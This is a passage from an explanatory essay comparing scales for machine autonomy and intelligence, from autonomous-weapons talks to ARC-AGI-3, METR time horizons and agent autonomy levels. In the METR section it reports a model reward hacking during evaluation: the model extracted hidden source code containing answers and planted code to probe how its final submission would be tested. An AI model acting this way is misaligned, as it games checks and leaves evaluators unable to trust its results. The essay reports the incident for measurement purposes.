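Jason Pittman's *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* proposes a measure for observers who lack the information that other measures need. For example, a formula by Meakin, who devised the SQuAL framework, subtracts the number of times a supervisor interacts with the system from the number of changes in the state of the environment, then divides the result by the number of changes. With 100 changes and 5 interactions, the result is 95%. An observer watching somebody else's drone can't apply this formula because they can't count the messages its operator sends.

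Pittman's method compares what the system does with what a person would do. The observer needs a table of recorded human actions, such as turning left or right, and writes these and the system's actions as two sequences. The score is the *edit distance* between them, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, and a larger distance means more autonomy.

Suppose a human driver goes straight, turns left, goes straight and turns right, while the observed car goes straight, turns right, goes straight and turns left. Replacing two actions makes the sequences match, so if each replacement counts as 1, the distance is 2. Pittman's table converts this to level 2 on the five-level SAE scale for cars. He treats the result as a minimum, since a system may be capable of more than it shows.

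The main weakness is the assumption that acting unlike a person is a sign of autonomy. How closely a machine resembles a person is weak evidence of who is making the decisions. A driverless car that had learned to drive exactly like a person would get the lowest level, while a machine controlled remotely by a clumsy operator could get a high one. Young's Turing-style test for aircraft made the opposite assumption, which is also unreliable, and gave higher marks to machines that observers mistook for pilots.

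The procedure also ignores any action that isn't in the human table, so it discards the least human behaviour, which ought to be the strongest evidence under Pittman's own assumption. More differences can accumulate over a longer observation, but Pittman gives no rule for adjusting for length, and a distance of 7 would exceed the highest value in his table. The SAE levels depend partly on what the driver must do if something fails, which an observer outside the car can't see.

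Pittman presents the method as theoretical and reports no test of it. He says it works only for behaviour with a recorded human equivalent, and that biased or deliberately misleading observations could distort the score. An enemy could program a drone to imitate a remote pilot, so a weapon's score is poor evidence of whether anyone is controlling it.

### The United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether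 it should be binding.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

The talks have moved away from a scale of autonomy. In 2018 the expert group warned that a general threshold would be difficult to set on technical criteria alone. Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce its three reasons: autonomy is a spectrum, people's understanding of it changes with technology, and different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. In its 2025 working draft, the group used no numbered levels and described the weapons by their functions, which are identifying or selecting a target and engaging it without human intervention.

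Before the conference, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) likewise defines the weapons by their functions and mentions no levels, but it is a news report, and the text the experts agreed on may differ.

A definition based on selecting and engaging targets would cover both the Harpy and the Phalanx, so negotiators would still have to decide which weapons to allow. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These tests are closer to Scharre's dimensions than to a ladder of levels, since predictability depends partly on the machine's complexity, and targeting people is a type of decision. Under these rules, a sentry gun that selected and shot people by itself would be illegal however well it worked, while a Phalanx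 shooting down missiles could remain in use with restrictions.

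## Intelligence tests meant for both people and machines

Most of the scales described so far classify machines by which decisions they make and who can stop them. Intelligence tests instead measure how well a person or machine achieves goals, regardless of what decisions they are allowed to make. The designer of a test has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and tasks chosen by people tend to suit people. Some researchers have tried to avoid this bias by including every task a computer could pose, or by observing how a system reacts instead of whether it succeeds. Others accept the bias and use human performance as the standard.

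### A score over every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared many psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

In their framework, an environment is anything that exchanges signals with the person or machine taking the test, which they call the agent. At each step the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent learns the goal from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats, so it doesn't need to understand language. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player eventually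 notices and changes the guess.

The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The symbol Σ means that the products are added up over every environment a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards total at most 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

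Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 2 and a weight of 1/4, and one with K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores 0.25. An agent that gets 0.5 in the simple one and 1 in the complex one scores 0.125 + 0.031, or about 0.16, although it has earned more reward in total. To match the first agent's score, it would need perfect results in four environments with K = 5, all of which the first agent failed.

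Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the next one, and an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights also have an odd effect on comparisons with people, because a program describing a hospital ward would be enormously long, so a doctor's success there would add almost nothing to the doctor's score.

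The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves the weight, so even a few bits matter. If another language described the second environment in 2 bits and the first in 5, the second agent would score 0.27 and the first 0.03.

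Nobody can calculate Υ, because there is no general way to calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop with the right output or run forever. Finding a 500-bit program proves that K is at most 500, but a shorter one might exist. Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. Legg and Veness worked on turning it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that more computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but the estimate is never certain to have reached it.

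Legg and Hutter's definition ranks some simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it only plays chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that remembers which actions brought rewards scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suggest that human brains may be so specialised for human senses that some learning programs would do better.

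A missile's guidance computer would fall even further behind the basic learner than Deep Blue would. It can receive signals and send commands, so an engineer could connect it to the simulated environments, but it cannot use rewards. It would keep steering towards whatever looked most like a target. A car's driving software would have the same problem unless it could learn from rewards during the test. The missile's independence after launch would not help it, because working unsupervised does not raise Υ. Young's intelligence score for aircraft, by contrast, rises with the aircraft's autonomy level.

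### Twenty people against a learning program

In 2011 a group led from the Technical University of Valencia gave people and a machine the same simplified test based on these ideas. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), adds details and the participants' comments.

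The test is a series of games on a small network of cells. The player moves from cell to cell while two other characters, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed pattern of moves. The player earns up to 1 point for sharing a cell with Good and loses up to 1 point for sharing one with Evil. Players aren't told which character is which. To do well, a player has to identify Good, learn its pattern and reach its next cell when it does. Moving at random gives an average reward of 0.

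Each test had seven games, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 moves, for a total of 350 moves per test. The group expected people to take about 20 minutes to finish.

The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation and updates it during play. The program received the characters' positions as strings of ones and zeros, while the people saw coloured squares and abstract symbols on a screen. The designers avoided pictures such as a skull for Evil because such hints would have helped only the people.

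Twenty doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50, each took one test, and the program took all twenty tests. The program's average reward was 0.259 and the people's was 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that they were equally good. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from roughly 0.05 in the people's favour to 0.09 in the program's, which is wide compared with scores of about 0.25.

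The test did measure difficulty to some extent. The group estimated the complexity of each pattern by compressing it with ordinary software, since K can't be computed. Rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for the program.

Several things favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, and used the best. The people had no practice, and most said they hadn't understood the games until about halfway through. Many had looked for meaning in the squares' colours, which had none. But the program also had little time to learn. In a separate trial on one network of eight cells, it played for 10,000 moves and reached an average of about 0.63. A program that simply followed Good got about 0.5, and one that could see Good's next move in advance got about 0.83. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought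 longer games might help the program more than the people.

The researchers concluded that people and machines can take the same test if only the presentation of the information changes. But they did not think this test put the two on a common scale, because none of them considered Q-learning very intelligent. They suspected the choice of environments. Favouring short descriptions had produced simple, repetitive environments in which Good and Evil never reacted to the player. These gave people little opportunity to cooperate or to apply what they had learned from one problem to the next, both of which people do well.

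The group rejected the result because it already knew which of the two was more intelligent. Psychologists do something similar when they check a new intelligence test against other signs of ability, so this approach is not unreasonable. But it only works where people agree on the ranking beforehand. If a test ranked a driverless car above a dog, few people would know whether to distrust the test.

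A machine's score on a human IQ test may not predict its other abilities. The psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take such tests, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, argued against it. Fairly simple programs had already scored well on IQ tests. A short test can predict a person's wider abilities because people who do well on a few kinds of puzzle usually do well on other mental tasks too, but a program written to solve number sequences may be unable to do anything else.

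A test must also let its subjects show what they can do. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who would have struggled with a conventional intelligence test because he could communicate only slowly. A better interface would have revealed his intelligence, but it would make little difference for a missile. Engineers could translate Good and Evil into heat sources and let the missile steer towards them, but it would pursue the hotter one, whichever it was, because it can't learn from the rewards.

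### Reactions instead of rewards

In *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (2014), the mathematician Hector Zenil proposed a test that needs no rewards. Zenil starts from the observation that no one would consider a robot intelligent if it always did the same thing or behaved at random. A general-purpose system should respond to its surroundings in an orderly way.

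To test this, an experimenter runs the system several times from different starting conditions, records its behaviour in each run and compresses the records. Repetitive behaviour compresses well, while random behaviour hardly compresses at all. If the compressed records are all about the same length, the system probably responds little to differences in its surroundings. Zenil compares the compression program to the questioner in a Turing test, with starting conditions as the questions and compressed lengths as the answers.

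Suppose three runs of 60 steps each produce records that compress to 100, 140 and 220 bytes. Successive sizes differ by 40 and 80 bytes, which add up to 120. Dividing this total by the number of steps and by the number of differences gives 120 / (60 × 2) = 1. The experimenter repeats this with longer runs, fits a line to the results, and takes the slope of the line as the system's score. A high score means changes in the input have growing effects on the system's behaviour. Zenil interprets the score as a measure of how easily someone could program the system to do different things.

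By this measure, a rock scores very low. So does a robot that copes only because its surroundings have been adapted to it, and fails to react when they become less favorable. Zenil illustrates the measure with cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to simple fixed rules. Some settle into a uniform state, while others generate patterns that compression software can't shorten much.

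Unusually, both a missile and a car could take this test. An experimenter would only have to vary the targets or the traffic and record the movements. A person could take it too, although a person remembers earlier runs and can't start again from the same state. But the score would depend on the starting conditions chosen, how finely the experimenter recorded the behaviour, and the compression program. Zenil accepts the dependence on the compression program because he thinks judgements of intelligence always depend partly on the observer.

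More importantly, the test doesn't check whether a reaction was useful. A missile that chased every decoy flare would react more to its surroundings than one that ignored flares and hit the aircraft. A nervous driver who braked for every shadow could likewise score higher than a calm one. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the test measures only one ingredient of it.

### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

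François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or program it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows, how much experience it needs and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. If two programs start with the same knowledge and come to play chess equally well, but one learns from a hundred games and the other from a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

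Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC to test this, and the ARC Prize Foundation now maintains its successors. The first two versions used still images. The test-taker saw a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed and had to work out the rule. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these versions measured passive fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without drawing on stored knowledge. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of interactive games that the player has to figure out while playing. The leaderboard plots each score against cost per task, because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence.

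ARC-AGI-3 uses a game format like the Valencia test's, but its early results were very different. It has 135 environments and a human baseline of 100%, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Both were leading models that did very well on most other tests.

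The gap closed within months. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. It reported a second score for Astra, 99.9%, on the same day. The two Astra scores differed because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and manages its record of what has happened. The 62.7% came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. The 99.9% came from a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the information the model keeps in view during a long game.

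Outside developers have also shown how much the software around a model matters. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, for $2,986. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game, and can write a working model of the game's rules, test it against what it has seen and use it to plan. The developers reported the score themselves, and it isn't comparable with scores on the private games, which nobody can study beforehand.

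Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one is better for predicting what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's software. The underwater vehicles raised a similar problem, though their missing skills were supplied by human operators rather than another program. People also do better with help. A player with a notebook would probably find a long game easier than a player without one, so a fair comparison would need a stated rule about notebooks.

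The 100% baseline shows that people can solve the games, but ranking a doctor against a bus driver would require their individual scores. A missile or a car could not take the test, because neither can read the screen or choose moves, and connecting their computers to the games would not enable them to learn the rules. A software agent that controlled a car could take the test separately, but its score would be little evidence of how well it drives.

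### Human working time as a unit

METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can do would take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page tracks the results. Most of the tasks involve software. In January, METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

METR pays or recruits skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate. The AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. In one way of writing the curve,

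p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose a system has a horizon of 4 hours and *b* is 1. It succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. With *b* at 2, a system with the same horizon succeeds at 94% of one-hour tasks and only 6% of 16-hour tasks. The 50% horizon alone therefore doesn't tell a user how reliable a system is on short jobs.

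A system with a ten-hour horizon is not necessarily ten times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, even though working time is a ratio scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption behind the curve that multiplying human time by the same factor always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

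The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, by as much as people normally differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not check.

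By May 2026, the best models had outgrown the tasks. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not measure anything longer reliably. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
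|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model had cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

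The choice between the two figures depends partly on what one wants to measure. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as instructed, which is what an employer would usually want to know. If cheating counts as success, the figure measures how often the model can get its work accepted, honestly or not. Neither figure shows what the model could have done if it had tried to solve every task honestly. METR used other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

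Even honest results may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on messy real projects. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that the models were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

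A missile can't take METR's test, and its own job can't be measured in human working time, because no person can steer a warhead into a fast jet by hand, however long they have. A car's job can be measured that way, but the time is a poor guide to difficulty, since five hours on an empty motorway may be easier than five minutes in a crowded market. People could take METR's test, and some did in order to set the times, but a good doctor with no training in programming would fail most of the tasks. A person's result would depend more on their profession than on their intelligence.

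### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

The final approach compares machines with people across a much wider set of abilities. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition, and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI are one attempt to grade it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches the range and quality of a well-educated adult's mental abilities.

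Hendrycks and colleagues chose which abilities to include based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of many human intelligence tests. The theory puts general ability at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and more specific ones below those. They selected ten broad areas, each worth up to 10 percentage points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

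OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since replaced both. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total, because GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories.

The equal weights are convenient but have no strong justification. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for storing memories would score 90%, although it could never learn a job as a new employee does. As with the averages in ALFUS, the lowest score would sometimes be a better guide than the total.

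A theory of human abilities may also divide machine abilities into the wrong categories. Psychologists inferred general ability from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This pattern needn't hold among machines. A pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't read, while few people who are excellent at arithmetic are illiterate. The ten scores can still describe a machine accurately, but they don't show that it has anything like general ability in the human sense.

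A car might earn a few points for vision if someone adapted the questions to its cameras, but it could not do most of the test. A missile would earn almost nothing. Some people would lose points for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A deaf doctor could lose up to 10 points for hearing, while a language model that processes sound could earn those points even though it could not examine a patient.

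## Scales for software agents built on language models

A software agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that plans and uses tools to reach a goal. Developers can put the same model in a chat window, where it only answers questions, or let it run for an hour with access to a user's files and email. Its test scores are the same in both cases, so most researchers who grade agents score independence separately from ability. They disagree about what an independence score should measure.

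### Comparing AI with skilled adults

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the scheme usually called Levels of AGI. The Google DeepMind team included Shane Legg, who had helped devise the universal intelligence formula. Unlike that formula, Levels of AGI compares machines with people.

For each task, the scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, have a separate column from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

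| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
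| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. They put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 because these could write short essays about as well as a typical skilled adult but were much worse at mathematics and at getting facts right.

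They left open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, and mentioned 90% only as an example. Under a 90% rule, a system at the 95th percentile on 89 of 100 tasks and the 40th percentile on the other 11 would be at level 1. A system at the 50th percentile on 90 tasks that failed the other 10 would be at level 2, although many employers would prefer the first system.

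Morris and colleagues proposed no test, so nobody can simply look up the level of a newer model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on their levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that the taxonomy is needed because empirical grounding is still lacking.

The levels describe what a system could do, even if nobody uses it that way. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but they thought it might be only competent in practice because most users did not know how to write instructions that produced its best pictures.

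### What capability makes possible

The same paper has a second scale, for autonomy, which describes how a person and an AI system share the work. The last column of the table gives the capability that Morris and colleagues thought would probably be enough for each arrangement to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability likely to make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None |
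| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and uses AI for minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

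Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. They give the example of a car that can drive anywhere by itself. People might still drive it themselves for pleasure, to practise, or to take a driving test. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant.

People can also grant an agent more autonomy than its capability justifies. By early 2026, experienced users of Claude Code often switched on automatic approval, although nobody had shown that its models outperformed 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expected general systems to be uneven, so a system at a low overall level might be good enough at one kind of work, such as programming, to do it with more autonomy. But the table gives only their predictions, which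 they did not test.

They also thought the top three levels would require the system to know when to ask for help. A high percentile on ordinary tasks does not guarantee this capability. A program might solve 95% of a company's accounting problems and be just as confident about the 5% it gets wrong.

### Four dimensions and a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent and identified four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They grade each property from 0 to 5, and the table condenses three of these scales. The *principal* is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group.

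| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Has no goal | Can do nothing in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
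| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Divides a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Can also create its own goals and interpret vague ones | Does every human cognitive task in all domains |

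Efficacy is the agent's power to change its surroundings. Its level depends on how much the agent can change and on where it acts. In a *simulated* environment, operators can often undo everything by resetting the system. In a *mediated* environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a *physical* environment, it moves or changes real objects directly.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
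|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

These categories do not suit software agents well. If an agent transfers money from a customer's account, the transfer is real, no person carries it out, and no object moves, so it belongs in none of the three columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves use a financial agent that trades on its own as an example of high impact. They present the matrix as a rough guide and say the weights may need adjusting.

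They profiled four systems, including a Waymo driverless car and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that they rated with access to tools such as web browser control.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car gets 4 for autonomy because it drives itself but may request help from staff in unusual situations. It gets 4 for efficacy because it moves among people and other vehicles and can't undo a collision. It gets only 2 for generality because all its tasks are part of driving. Claude worked in more domains, but it mostly affected the world through its users and relied on them more often.

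Adding up the scores would put the car ahead by 14 to 13 but hide the individual scores, which are the useful part of the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the scores separate because each is relevant to a different safeguard. Agents with more autonomy need closer monitoring, and those with more efficacy need stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want. A very general agent may cause trouble in several industries at once, and rules written for one industry would not cover what it does in the others.

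A profile also shows what has changed when developers modify an agent. If they give a chatbot access to a company's payment system, its efficacy may increase sharply while its generality stays the same. A profile therefore describes a model with particular tools in a particular setting, and developers would have to revise it after every important change.

The dimensions overlap more than the table suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the SAE scale for cars, and the lower levels depend on how many tasks the agent can do, which is close to generality. The scores also involve judgement. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy partly because people start and end its games. But it chooses every move itself, so another evaluator might give it a 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not test whether evaluators would agree.

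They do not regard level 5 autonomy as a goal, because it means the principal has lost control. They make an exception for a system that is wholly contained, reliably aligned with what people want, and limited in what it can do. A program that plays Go against itself on an isolated computer might qualify, but examples would be hard to find among agents that do useful work on the open internet.

### Five roles for the user

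*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user can be a person or another program. The paper names each level after the user's role, so "consultant" describes the user, whereas in *Levels of AGI* it describes the AI.

A hypothetical example uses one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level to show that the levels do not depend on capability. Each time, the user asks the agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

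| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and leads the work | Makes all the important decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks for the user's views on sources and direction | Gives feedback and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
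| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an important decision | Approves or rejects what the agent proposes |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report, finding its own way around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent stays at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult the user before every action. A simple agent that does calculations in the background all day, with no one checking them, has high autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator.

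Both examples convincingly show what developers can do, but not whether they can safely give a weak agent any level of autonomy. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. At the observer level, it completes a 20-step task correctly only 36% of the time. If a user checks and corrects its work after every five steps, it needs to get only five steps right in a row, which it does 77% of the time.

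An agent with a 36% success rate may still be safe if its task is to suggest names for a new product, because bad suggestions waste some computing time but can be ignored. The same success rate could be disastrous if the agent is reorganising a hospital's patient records. Feng and colleagues allow for this when they suggest giving weak agents autonomy over simple, well-defined tasks and confining observer-level agents to closed environments. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, a weak agent can safely have high autonomy if it has very low efficacy.

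An off-switch adds little protection unless somebody notices the problem in time. For example, an agent that sends a thousand wrong invoices in a minute will probably finish before anyone reads the log.

A weak agent can also be dangerous below the observer level. An agent at level 4 has to recognise which decisions are important enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues admit that this may be hard. An agent that mistakes a customer database for a temporary file may delete it without asking. Level 1 requires the least judgement from the agent because the user decides when to involve it. Developers can choose the level without changing the agent's capabilities, but those capabilities and the possible damage limit which levels are safe.

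### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would need renewal.

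Developers could use certificates to predict how agents would behave when combined. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a group of level 5 agents might barely communicate and would be hard to steer. Certificates could also improve safety tests. A test of whether an agent can earn money alone might miss an agent that stops for a single approval, although it would be almost as risky as one that needs no approval if a user clicked "yes".

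Many agents, including Claude Code, let users change how much approval the agent needs. A certifier would therefore have to examine every setting, and a certificate for the maximum level of autonomy would not show outsiders which setting a user had chosen.

The certifier also needs a way to measure an agent's level. Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until it succeeds. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

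This test conflicts with the paper's own definition of the levels. The levels describe how much involvement the design gives the user, which is closer to granted autonomy, but the test measures how much help the agent needs, which is a matter of autonomous capability. Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent reaches 60% alone and 85% with advice, which puts it at level 3. If the developer replaced the model with one that reached 82% alone, the agent would rise to level 5, although it still asked for advice at all the same points. To check the design, a certifier could instead put the agent in situations where it ought to ask and count how often it does.

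### Reading the code

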